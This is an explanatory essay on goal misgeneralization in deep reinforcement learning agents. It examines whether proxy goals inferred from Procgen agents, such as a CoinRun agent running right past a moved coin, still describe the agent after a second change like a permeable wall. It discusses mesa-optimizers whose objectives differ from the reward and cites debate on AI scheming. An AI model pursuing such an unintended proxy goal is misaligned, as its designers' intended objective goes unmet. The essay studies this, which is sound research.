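# Do the proxy goals ascribed to deep reinforcement learning agents hold across different changes of environment?

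## The agents, the games and the idea of a proxy goal

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Much of the research uses video games, because a researcher can train a network on one version of a game and test it on another. Trained networks sometimes still play the changed game skilfully but pursue something that was never rewarded. Observers then say that the network learned a proxy goal, which they name, for example, "go right" or "collect keys". They base the name on the network's behaviour under one particular change, and it may or may not predict what the same network does under a different one.

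### How the agents learn

At each step, an agent receives an observation from its environment and picks an action. The environment then updates and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. It assigns a probability, written π(*a* | *s*), to each action *a* in every situation *s*. An episode is one run through the game, from the start to success, death or a time limit.

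Training aims at the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counted for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) sets it at 0.999 for CoinRun, a running-and-jumping game, because an optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. A reward of 10 is then worth about 9.5 from 50 steps away and about 6.1 from 500 steps away. A detour of twenty steps reduces its value by about 2 percent, so training discourages wasted movement only slightly.

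The usual training method in these games is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues' *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). A recent survey, *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), still ranks it as the most widely used algorithm among those that learn from the current policy's own experience. PPO trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much return is still to come from a given situation.

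Training then runs in a loop. The actor plays for a while to collect a batch of experience. For each action, PPO compares what followed with what the critic had predicted, and the difference is the action's advantage. PPO makes actions that turned out better than predicted more probable and the others less probable. It also limits how much the policy can change in response to a single batch. In the usual settings for these games, once an action's probability has risen by a fifth since the batch began, raising it further does not improve the training objective. PPO then discards the batch, and the actor plays again.

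Two features of this arrangement matter when inferring goals from behavior. First, the critic is used only during training and, as *Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets* (2025) notes, has no function at evaluation, so an observer of a test sees only the actor's behavior. Second, in the games below, the actor's input is an image of the screen and does not include the reward. Reward shaped the network through past updates, but an agent that runs past a coin during a test gets no signal that it has missed anything.

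### The games and the networks

Most of the evidence comes from altered versions of Procgen, a set of 16 simple arcade-style games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built Procgen to test whether agents learn skills or merely memorize levels, and described it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program generates each level from a random number, which determines the layout, the obstacles and the look of the background, so the supply of levels is practically endless. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they played unfamiliar levels about as well as familiar ones.

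The first experiments on proxy goals in these games, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), used far more levels than that. Unless otherwise stated, the agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Simple memorization of levels is therefore a poor explanation of their behavior.

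The agent receives the screen as a color image of 64×64 pixels and chooses one of 15 actions. It processes the image with a convolutional network, which slides small filters across it. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel, and each number is called an activation. The networks are tiny by current AI standards. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a maze-playing network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. The actor and critic share all but their final layers, but their outputs need not be consistent when the game is changed.

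The networks also have no memory. They receive each frame without the ones before it, so an agent has to identify whatever it pursues from the current frame alone. In CoinRun it cannot even tell its own speed, because the Procgen version of the game no longer paints the character's velocity onto the image. Nor can it remember a coin that has left the screen and turn back for it, as a person could. This limits what words like "goal" can mean for these agents.

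Three games recur, each in a version that Langosco and colleagues adapted from Procgen.

In **CoinRun**, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin, which gives the only reward and ends the episode. The coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, in training, but at a random reachable spot in the test.

**The cheese maze.** A mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a randomly generated maze. In training, the cheese is in the top-right corner or, in some versions, anywhere in a small region around that corner. In the test, it can be anywhere in the maze.

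In the keys and chests game, the agent walks through a maze picking up keys, each of which opens one chest. It is rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels have twice as many chests as keys, and test levels reverse that ratio.

### Intended goals, proxy goals and lost skill

The *intended goal* is what the agent is rewarded for in training: reaching the coin, reaching the cheese, or opening chests. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that leads to nearly the same behavior during training. "Get to the right-hand end" is a proxy for "get to the coin" as long as the coin is always there. The proxy in keys and chests is looser. Collecting keys is never the same as opening chests, but where keys are scarce, an agent that collects every key will open nearly as many chests as it can.

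A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it is tested on. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from the milder case where new test levels come from the same generator with the same settings. Standard Procgen tests are examples of the milder case, while moving the coin is a distribution shift.

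Not every shift can expose a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Training on such a level can never penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy well. In a *distinguishing level*, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible intended return by more than a set amount, *C*. The relevant shift is from training levels that are almost all non-distinguishing to test levels that are mostly distinguishing. Moving the cheese does not always make a level distinguishing, because a corner-seeking mouse will still collect the cheese if it lies on the only path to the corner.

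*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its skills under a distribution shift but pursues something other than the intended goal. It differs from a badly written reward because it can arise when the specification is correct, as Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) stress in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. CoinRun, for example, rewards the agent only for getting the coin.

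It also differs from plain loss of skill, which is the more common failure. The CoinRun agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on small sets of levels did markedly worse on new levels of the same game, with the coin in its usual place, but that is no reason to ascribe a new goal to them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order in a 3D world by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its picture upside down, the agent lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still moved competently around every obstacle, but it used that skill to follow the partner and accumulated penalties.

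Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to calculate which of the two failures has occurred. They compute how probable an agent's path is if the agent was heading for one of a list of possible goals, and how probable it is if the agent was following a fixed rule that turns local views into moves, with no goal involved. If the path is more probable on average under the goal hypothesis and the reward is low, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. They tried this in a 20×20 grid. Paths that led reliably to the old goal position were classed as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, while paths that wandered at random until they struck a familiar route got 0.07. But these paths were built by hand to imitate each kind of failure, and the researchers concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, the maze and the keys, the goal is still an *inferred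 goal*, one that a person ascribes after watching the agent.

Shah and colleagues are more explicit about how little they mean by ascribing a goal to an agent. They define an agent's behavior as consistent with a goal in a given setting if the behavior there can be viewed as performing that task well. Several goals may be consistent with the same behavior, and the network need not contain any representation of a goal. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the test setting, meaning that it could perform the task after a little further tuning. An agent that had to learn almost from scratch to reach a coin on a high ledge would lack the necessary skill, whatever goals one ascribed to it.

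Both definitions tie the inferred goal to the test where it was observed, and neither implies that the goal will still describe the agent when something else changes.

### One change, then another

In CoinRun, the agent's behaviour fits more than one proxy goal. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent mostly ran past it to the end of the level, and they named its goal "move right". But the coin had always been beside a wall during training, and that wall was still at the right-hand end of the test levels. An agent heading for the wall would have behaved the same way, a possibility Langosco and colleagues raise themselves.

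Another test changes the wall instead, so that the character can walk through it. If "go right" describes the agent, it should run on into the space beyond. If "go to the wall" does, it should stop there, or turn back after overshooting. When tested with such a wall, the agent ran on through. Changing the wall is a *second shift*, meaning a further change, to a feature that stayed fixed in the test from which the observer inferred the goal.

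Running the first test on a thousand more levels gives a firmer estimate of how often the agent skips the coin, but it does not add a second shift. The platforms, saws and coin positions change, but the wall is still at the end of every level, so we would expect the same behavior whether the agent's goal is to move right or to reach the wall. In their survey of test environments, Kirk and colleagues identify the underlying weakness, which is that when a single random number decides everything about a level, the experimenter can generate more levels but cannot choose what varies. They recommend environments that combine random generation with features a researcher can set directly. A second shift needs an environment of this kind.

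Retraining with a new seed does not test an agent under a second shift either. The *training seed* is the random number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training levels, so a new seed produces a new agent. Langosco and colleagues report that their results held across several seeds. This is good evidence that this kind of training tends to produce this kind of behavior in this kind of test, but it is no evidence of how any one of those agents would respond to a different change.

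The table lists, for each game, the first change and one feature which that change left alone.

| Game | Reward comes from | First change | Still as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | reaching the coin | coin at a random spot | wall at the right-hand end |
| Cheese maze | reaching the cheese | cheese anywhere in the maze | mouse starts at the bottom left |
| Keys and chests | opening chests | more keys than chests | screen shows held keys at the top right |

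Changing anything in the last column while keeping the same trained network would test the inferred goal again. The change must be small enough that the agent keeps its skills and still gets somewhere, because otherwise the test isn't informative about goals. If a mouse placed in an unfamiliar part of the maze only bumps against walls, the prediction based on "go to the corner" is wrong, but no other goal would have given a better one, and the failure may be a loss of skill, as with the upside-down picture.

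## What one goal, several drives or no goal would each predict

An observer who has watched a CoinRun agent run past moved coins may describe its goal as "go right". How the agent will behave after a second change of environment depends on what produced that behavior. The network may pursue one goal in every environment, or it may have several learned drives whose strength varies with the situation. It may also have no goal in any useful sense, only a mapping from images to actions. All three possibilities are consistent with the agent running past the coin in a thousand levels.

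### Three accounts of the same agent

The theory behind the *single-goal account* comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective. Training selects networks only by the reward they collect, so a mesa-objective that differs from the reward can survive as long as it leads to the same behavior. In their toy example, an agent gets a reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the doors turn blue and other red objects appear, the agent will head for whichever its mesa-objective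 favors.

Because the reward is not used after training, Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer's behavior under a distribution shift to follow the mesa-objective more reliably than the reward. An observer who has correctly identified that objective can also use it to predict behavior under the next shift. They assume that internal search is enough to produce a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. They also argue that memory favors mesa-optimization, because it lets a network spread a long computation over many steps. The Procgen agents have no memory, so by this reasoning they are poor candidates for mesa-optimization.

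Langosco and colleagues make a weaker claim. They define an agent's *behavioral objective* as the reward function it appears to optimize while earning little of the intended reward, and they say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The single-goal account then claims only that one reward function, identified after the first shift, still describes the agent's behavior after the second. An agent that keeps its skills but heads for something else would refute this, whereas one that gets stuck would not. A defender can fairly reply that the reward function was misidentified, and that "go right" should have been "go to the wall", but the new description must then predict the agent's behavior under a change that it was not chosen to fit.

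*Context-dependent drives* come from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner devised to explain human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley research center where Turner was a postdoc, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, formed by reinforcement. When a friend smiles, a person's reward center responds and strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. This explanation extends easily to the mouse. Each time it reaches cheese in the top-right corner, training strengthens whatever contributed to its moves, which may include both a response to the sight of cheese and a tendency to take corridors leading up and to the right, and nothing in training forces these to merge into one goal.

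Mini and colleagues turned this into a testable claim about a maze-playing network. If features of the maze predict which of two goals the network pursues, the choice depends on context and isn't random. If an agent has several drives, its behavior after a second shift should be mixed but follow a pattern. The agent should be more likely to go for something that attracts it when that thing is moved closer, and it should sometimes take a detour for each thing that attracts it. The evidence would count against several drives if nothing about the situation predicted the agent's choices better than their overall frequency does, or if the agent stuck to a single goal however easy the other became to reach.

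Fabien Roger, commenting on an exposition of shard theory, asked what it predicts beyond the fact that a neural network estimates value, given that neural networks often learn context-dependent things anyway. The objection is serious for loose versions of the theory, because an observer who is allowed to add a new drive after every surprise can explain any behavior. It is much weaker if the observer lists the drives and their triggers before changing the environment a second time.

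Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay against the expectation that AI systems will scheme, clearly states the *no-goal account*. In the view they call goal reductionism, talk of goals is a way of sorting patterns of behavior. A network learns heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may or may not choose to summarize these as a goal.

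They argue that this holds even for a system with an explicit internal objective. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many possible operation plans and a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice suit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' description of an optimizer, but the system's behavior also depends on which plans the language model tends to propose. Given a vast number of plans, it would pick ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, but it would not try to prevent lawsuits by every available means. This thought experiment shows that a system can have an internal objective without pursuing it coherently, but it doesn't show that this is usually the case.

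The second and third accounts both involve heuristics that depend on context, and they are hard to tell apart. A drive is a pull toward an outcome, so a mouse drawn to cheese should be able to reach it by an unfamiliar route. A reaction links an image to an action, and the agent will repeat that action wherever the image looks similar, even if doing so achieves nothing. On the no-goal account, an agent facing a second shift should therefore repeat what it learned to do in response to the most similar training images. The account would be less plausible if the agent reached the same outcome by different means in places where its old reactions would have taken it elsewhere.

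"Go right" is hard to classify as a goal or a reaction, because a CoinRun agent can reach the right-hand end by holding one direction and jumping at obstacles. A level where the agent must first go a long way left to reach the right-hand end would distinguish the two, provided the agent had the skill to play it. Belrose and Pope do not say which learned patterns gain influence in which unfamiliar situations, so their view does not predict how an agent would behave after any particular second shift.

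### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between a goal and no goal into a calculation, and this is the one that Langosco and colleagues built into their definition of goal misgeneralization. A device is a rule that links what a system perceives to what it does. An agent is a system that acts more or less optimally for some goal. The observer does not know which rule or which goal to consider, and so averages over many:

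P(τ | agent) = Σ_R η(R) · P(τ | R)

P(τ | device) = Σ_d η(d) · P(τ | d)

Here τ is a trajectory, the agent's path through one episode. R ranges over possible reward functions and d over possible rules. The weight η is the probability that the observer gives each of them in advance. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = P(τ | agent) / [P(τ | agent) + P(τ | device)].

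For a policy with a low test reward, Langosco and colleagues check whether P(τ | agent) is greater than P(τ | device) on average.

The calculation also needs a value for P(τ | R), the probability of a path given a goal. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes one of the best moves for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. They then average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so that an agent that pursues a goal imperfectly still counts as pursuing it. They report results as negative natural logarithms of probability, measured in nats. A lower number means a more probable path, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

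In one of their examples, a system took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away. Its path took 72.0 nats to describe as an agent's and 83.5 as a device's, so it still counted as goal-directed. In another, a system moved straight ahead and turned whenever it met a wall. Its path took 45.6 nats to describe as an agent's and only 20.1 as a device's, so it did not count as goal-directed, although an onlooker might say that the system wanted to avoid walls.

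Langosco and colleagues' 20×20 grid gave these results for the paths they built by hand:

| Kind of path | −log P(τ \| agent) | −log P(τ \| device) | P(agent \| τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads for the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| heads for the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| wanders until it strikes a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| heads for the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

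The second row represents goal misgeneralization. The gap between 14.1 and 30 means the path is about eight million times more probable if an agent produced it than if a device did.

However, each device in this comparison perceives only what kind of square lies ahead in the direction of its last move. A Procgen network receives the whole screen, and a mapping from whole screens to actions can do far more than these devices can. Orseau and colleagues point out that it can be natural to describe even a purely reactive system in terms of goals. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short. The 0.9999 in the table therefore shows that a goal describes the path better than a short-sighted reflex does,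 but not whether a convolutional network has anything more than a very good set of reactions.

### One goal for ten episodes, or ten goals

The definition has another gap, which matters more for second shifts. Langosco and colleagues score each trajectory separately, with a new sum over goals each time. Consider an agent that goes to the top-right corner in one episode, to the middle of the left-hand wall in the next and to some other square in the third. It passes every time, because some goal fits each path well. Over a series of episodes τ₁, τ₂ and so on, scoring this way amounts to a product of sums:

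fresh goals: Π_i Σ_R η(R) · P(τ_i | R)

The claim that the agent has one goal throughout needs a sum of products instead:

shared goal: Σ_R η(R) · Π_i P(τ_i | R)

In the second formula, a goal contributes much only if it fits all the episodes. An observer can get the same result by updating the probabilities of the goals after each episode and using the updated probabilities as the starting point for the next.

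If walls are ignored, the grid has 400 squares and so 400 possible goals, each with a weight of 1/400. Suppose that an agent plays ten episodes and that only one goal fits each path well. With a fresh goal for each episode, the factor 1/400 applies ten times and adds 10 × ln 400 = 59.9 nats to the negative log probability of the paths given their goals. With a shared goal, it applies once and adds 6.0 nats. If the agent did head for the same square every time, the ten paths are therefore 400⁹, or about 2.6 × 10²³, times as probable with a shared goal as with fresh goals.

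If the agent headed for different squares, the shared goal does badly. Take an episode of *T* moves in which one of the four possible moves is best at each step, and suppose that *k* of the agent's moves were the best ones for the goal in question. Orseau and colleagues' formula then gives a cost of

ln(*T* + 1) + ln [*T*! / (*k*! (*T* − *k*)!)] + (*T* − *k*) ln 3.

For 20 moves, this comes to 3.0 nats if all are best and 26.2 nats if only 10 are. Using the wrong goal for one episode therefore adds about 23 nats compared with using the right one, while naming a new goal adds only 6. When the paths are this clear, a few episodes are enough to tell a steady goal from a changing one.

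The result also depends on how the observer describes the goals. Besides the fixed squares, Langosco and colleagues include the goal square, wherever it is in that episode, as a candidate. Without it, an agent that reliably found a randomly placed goal would seem to pursue a different square every time. Anyone testing a game agent has to make the same kind of choice, because which episodes look like the pursuit of one goal depends on whether that goal is described as "the corner", "the cheese" or "up and to the right".

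Orseau and colleagues did allow for changes of goal, though within an episode. Under their *switching prior*, an agent drops its current goal at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1) and otherwise keeps it. If the goal never changes, this adds at most ln(*t* + 1) nats to the negative log probability of the agent's path by step *t*. In their example, a system headed for one balloon but turned away before reaching it and went to another. With one fixed goal, the negative log probability of its path was 92.1 nats if it was an agent and 64.5 if it was a device, so it would have counted as a device. With the switching prior, the agent figure fell to 30.3.

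Langosco and colleagues left out the switching prior, so their test is strict about changes of goal within an episode but lenient about changes between episodes. A mouse that sets off for the cheese and turns toward the corner halfway may be classified as a device with no goal, while one that goes to the cheese in one maze and the corner in the next is classified as an agent both times.

The same prior can be applied to whole episodes instead of steps, which gives a middle course between one permanent goal and ten unrelated ones. The table sets out what each description adds to the cost of the paths, if it fits the agent's behavior:

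| Description of ten episodes | Added cost | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| one goal throughout, no switching allowed | ln 400 | 6.0 |
| one goal, replaced once after the fifth episode | 2 ln 400 + ln 50 | 15.9 |
| two goals, with a coin toss before each episode | 2 ln 400 + 10 ln 2 | 18.9 |
| a fresh goal in each episode | 10 ln 400 | 59.9 |

The drives account improves on the third row by replacing the coin toss with a rule for which situations bring out which goal. Over ten episodes, a perfect rule would save only 10 ln 2 = 6.9 nats, minus the nats needed to state the rule, but over a thousand it could save as much as 693 nats. Observers therefore need many more trials to show that context governs an agent's choices than to show that the agent has more than one goal.

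### Why one shift leaves several goals standing

A calculation of this kind can only separate goals that call for different behavior in the levels tested. For a pair of goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' division into non-distinguishing and distinguishing levels states this condition formally. Let R be the intended goal, R′ a proxy goal and θ a level. Write Best(R, θ) for the set of policies with the highest expected return under R in that level, and Best_C(R, θ) for the policies that come within *C* of the highest. A level is non-distinguishing if

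Best(R′, θ) ⊆ Best(R, θ),

where ⊆ means "is contained in", and *C*-distinguishing if

Best(R′, θ) ⊄ Best_C(R, θ).

A level is distinguishing if even one proxy-optimal policy lies outside Best_C(R, θ), so an observer may still be unable to tell from an agent's behaviour there which goal it is pursuing. For example, an open room might have several equally short routes to the corner, one of which crosses the cheese. The room is distinguishing because a corner-seeking mouse might take another route and miss the cheese. But if the mouse takes the route across the cheese, its path fits both goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore call such levels "possibly" distinguishing. They focus on training, and prove that an agent can end up pursuing the proxy if distinguishing levels are rare enough among those it trains on.

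The definition also depends on which two goals are being compared. A level with a moved coin distinguishes "reach the coin" from both "go right" and "go to the wall", but it does not distinguish those two proxies from each other. Each shift groups together the goals that call for the same behavior in the new levels. An observer can tell from the agent's behavior which group fits, but needs a second shift to distinguish the goals within that group.

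Langosco and colleagues connect this with a distinction that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh drew in 2016 about inferring rewards from behavior. Some goals are indistinguishable because they are in effect the same goal. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change which policy is best. Other goals look the same so far but would lead to different behavior in some situation nobody has observed. More tests can help only in this second case, which Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability.

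Training, like observation, cannot distinguish between goals that produce the same actions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment where pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else lights it. The reward arrives when the lamp lights, so the delay shows in principle that the reward depends on the light rather than the press. But an agent that wants to press buttons and one that wants light will press equally often and collect the same reward, so training favors neither. Disconnecting the lamp would distinguish the two agents.

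Belrose and Pope discuss an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at little black dots. Where most dots are flies, both aims feed the frog equally well, and for any environment one can invent further aims that would have served it as well. Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, reply that his mistake was to assume a precise inner goal. Testing an agent doesn't require settling that dispute. The frog's response to dots that are not flies will distinguish the two descriptions, and a finer distinction that makes no difference in any situation that could arise doesn't matter for predicting what the frog will do.

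An observer who does not know how rational an agent is cannot identify its goal from its behaviour alone, however many tests are run. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a policy can be split into a reward function and a planning method in more than one way. A mouse that ends up in the corner in every maze may value the corner and plan well, or it may value everything except the corner and plan as badly as possible. Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out all the wrong splits. The observer has to bring in assumptions about the agent's competence from elsewhere, and in the agents-and-devices calculation the assumption is that an agent mostly picks the best moves for its goal.

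This matters little for predicting behavior after a second shift, because the two mice behave identically in every maze and either description gives the right forecast. The difference would matter to someone who wanted to satisfy the mouse's preferences or make it a better planner.

### Rewriting several drives as one goal

A defender of the single-goal account could also reply that if a mouse goes to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others, a single, complicated utility function can still give the highest score to exactly those choices. Rohin Shah pointed out in "Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior" that any behavior maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to everything else. Hubinger and colleagues apply this point to a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle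 cap, and add that knowing this is neither interesting nor useful. If such rewriting is allowed without limit, no experiment could count against the single-goal account, and no one could use it to predict what an agent will do after the next change of environment.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, proposes calling a system goal-directed only if treating it as pursuing a goal is the most efficient way to predict it. Its example is a robot that just twitches. One program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the world, work out the consequences of every possible movement and choose the one that scores best on a utility function made to favor twitching. The second program is longer and predicts nothing more.

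Readers of the reply objected that this depends on who is predicting, since many people find it easiest to think of their laptops as having goals. This is a real limitation, because someone who has a game agent's weights can predict its behavior perfectly by running the network, without mentioning goals. A goal is useful only as a shorter description that lets people predict roughly what the agent will do in levels nobody has run.

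Some rewritings do pass this test. Suppose the mouse values the cheese 2 percent more than the corner, can have only one of them, and discounts at 0.999 per step. It should then choose the cheese unless the cheese is more than about 20 steps farther away than the corner. This utility function has two terms and makes a definite prediction for every new maze. It also describes two drives well, so no test could distinguish the single-goal account from the drives account in this case.

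The two-term utility function and the drives account make different predictions when the choice depends on something that affects neither the prizes nor the paths to them. Suppose the cheese and the corner are equally many steps away in two mazes, but in the second the cheese is just behind a wall, close to the mouse in a straight line. The utility function predicts the same choice in both mazes. A drive triggered by how close the cheese looks on the screen would be stronger in the second, and Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance does affect their network in this way. A bonus for choosing cheese that looks close could be added to the utility function, but this would only build the drive's trigger into it, because the bonus doesn't depend on where the mouse ends up or how soon it gets there.

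With enough additions of this kind, a utility function can match anything the agent has done so far. An observer can recognize this rewriting because the function needs another term after each change, like the fresh goals in the grid, which require a further 6 nats with every episode. A function that the observer fixes after the first shift and leaves unchanged after the second makes a prediction that could fail.

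## CoinRun: moving the coin, then changing the wall

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) ran the first test of a CoinRun agent's goal in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When they moved the coin, their agent still got past enemies and chasms but generally touched the coin only by accident. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a post announcing these results, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) reported the same behavior in a network that other researchers had trained and published. Shah and colleagues later got the same result with their own agents.

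Koch and colleagues describe the proxy goal in one passage as reaching the far right end of the level and in another as simply moving right. They suspect that training favors moving right because it is such a simple rule for choosing actions, but the coin test can't check this, since an agent with either goal would go past the coin. "The end of the level" could also mean the place where the coin used to be, the wall, or as far right as the game lets the character go.

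### A wall the agent can walk through

In the published version of the study, Langosco and colleagues added the test that separates these descriptions. They moved the coin, as in the coin test, and also made the end wall permeable. They had to move the coin because touching it ends the episode, so an agent that reached it at the wall could not cross.

The agent kept moving right and passed through in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. If the episodes are independent, the true rate of stopping or turning back is below about 2.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The count excludes episodes in which the agent died or got stuck on the way. That is reasonable for studying what the agent does at the wall, but the 100 percent crossing rate does not measure how often the agent gets that far.

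The result favors "move right" over "go to the wall". It carries some of the evidential weight of a successful prediction, because the preprint had proposed "move right" a year earlier.

Apart from the wall, the two tests are similar. In both, the levels run from left to right, the character starts at the far left, and the behavior that counts as evidence is continuing to move right, which the agent has done since its first step.

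This makes the wall test much weaker evidence that "move right" is a goal at all. In training, an episode ended the moment the character touched the coin, so the agent never had to stand at the wall or find its way back to it. Near the wall, it learned only about approaching from the left. A network that only repeats what it did in similar-looking images, as the no-goal account supposes, would also have walked through 114 times. The wall test rules out one rival description of the goal but barely changes the case for either the drives account or the no-goal account.

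### The critic's forecast

The trained system also contains a critic, whose output suggests a different goal. The only reward in CoinRun is for the coin, so the critic in effect estimates the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted for the time it will take. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of what a CoinRun network detects on the screen, describes the critic's output this way. In training, the end wall is as reliable a sign of success as the coin, and the coin covers very few pixels.

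Langosco and colleagues fed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The average forecast was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the forecast, and found that the end wall had at least as much influence as the coin. These measurements are rough because the direction of an influence was often hard to interpret (buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the forecast), and they accept that the coin may still matter somewhat.

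In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the critic's forecast peaked around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept walking. Anyone who had taken that peak for the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted every time that the agent would stop there.

It goes too far to conclude that the network has two goals, one in the actor and one in the critic, because the critic only predicts reward and does not choose actions, and its high predictions at the wall were correct throughout training. A defender of the single-goal account can fairly reply that only the actor matters after training. But then the account covers only one of the network's outputs, and the critic can't help us find out what the goal is.

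The actor and critic can disagree because they need different information. Choosing a move in CoinRun rarely requires knowing how far away the end of the level is, but forecasting reward does. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that, in Procgen games generally, the features that suffice for playing well do not suffice for accurate forecasts, and that a network that has to do both may come to rely on incidental features of its training levels. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared shared networks with separate ones for actor and critic. With separate networks, the actor's internal representations carried more information about which action the agent took and less about what the next representation would be. The critic's representations changed in the opposite direction.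 The disagreement in CoinRun therefore looks like one case of a general difference between choosing actions and forecasting reward, although in Langosco and colleagues' agent it arose even with nearly all the layers shared.

### Hilton's comments

Earlier evidence on the critic was harder to interpret. Hilton and colleagues studied a network with a feature that responds to coins, and coins raised its forecast. In one frame the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall for a coin, and the forecast jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step. jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to this network in levels with moved coins. There, the coin generally did not raise the forecast, and the features that responded to coins also responded to buzzsaws or colored ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive. In one episode they followed from start to finish, the forecast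 may have reacted to the coin, but it reacted far more strongly when the right-hand wall came into view.

Jacob Hilton, who had co-written the study of that network, replied under the post. On the behavior he agreed completely: he had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level and not to the coin. (He was writing before the wall test appeared, so this can't be taken as a vote for the wall over "move right".)

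He had reservations about the analysis of the network's internals. The published network had trained on the original CoinRun, which shows velocity in the corner of the screen, but the levels with moved coins came from the Procgen version, which has no such display. The test levels therefore differed from the training levels more than jbkjr and Langosco had realized, and the missing display could partly explain the network's weaker response to coins.

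Hilton also noted that they had used the altered levels both to pick out the network's main features and to measure how much each contributed to the forecast, so a coin feature might have survived but become too weak to be picked. He added that showing the images that activate a feature most, the usual way to illustrate it, can make a feature that is only slightly sensitive to coins look like a coin detector.

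His warning applies to the borrowed network but not to the later results on the critic, because Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents on levels adapted from Procgen. The mix-up may even be useful as evidence about behavior. The borrowed network still ran to the right-hand end after the coin had moved and its velocity display had vanished. The missing display amounts to a second, unplanned shift, and the network's behavior still fit "go right". This is weak evidence, since jbkjr and Langosco mention it only in a footnote and give no count of episodes.

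### Whether the coin keeps some pull

An agent that ignores coins will still pick up those in its path, so the number it collects means little without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues compared their standard agent with what an agent that couldn't see the coin would do. The standard agent missed the coin less often, but seeing the coin should have made no difference if the agent had learned only to move right.

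One explanation is that the coin still attracts the agent a little, too little to make it turn around but enough to change its path. The other is that the agent and the blind agent take different routes for reasons unrelated to the coin. The comparison isolates the coin's effect only if the two would otherwise run and jump in the same way. Coins lie at reachable spots, so an agent that lands on more platforms will touch more coins without seeking them.

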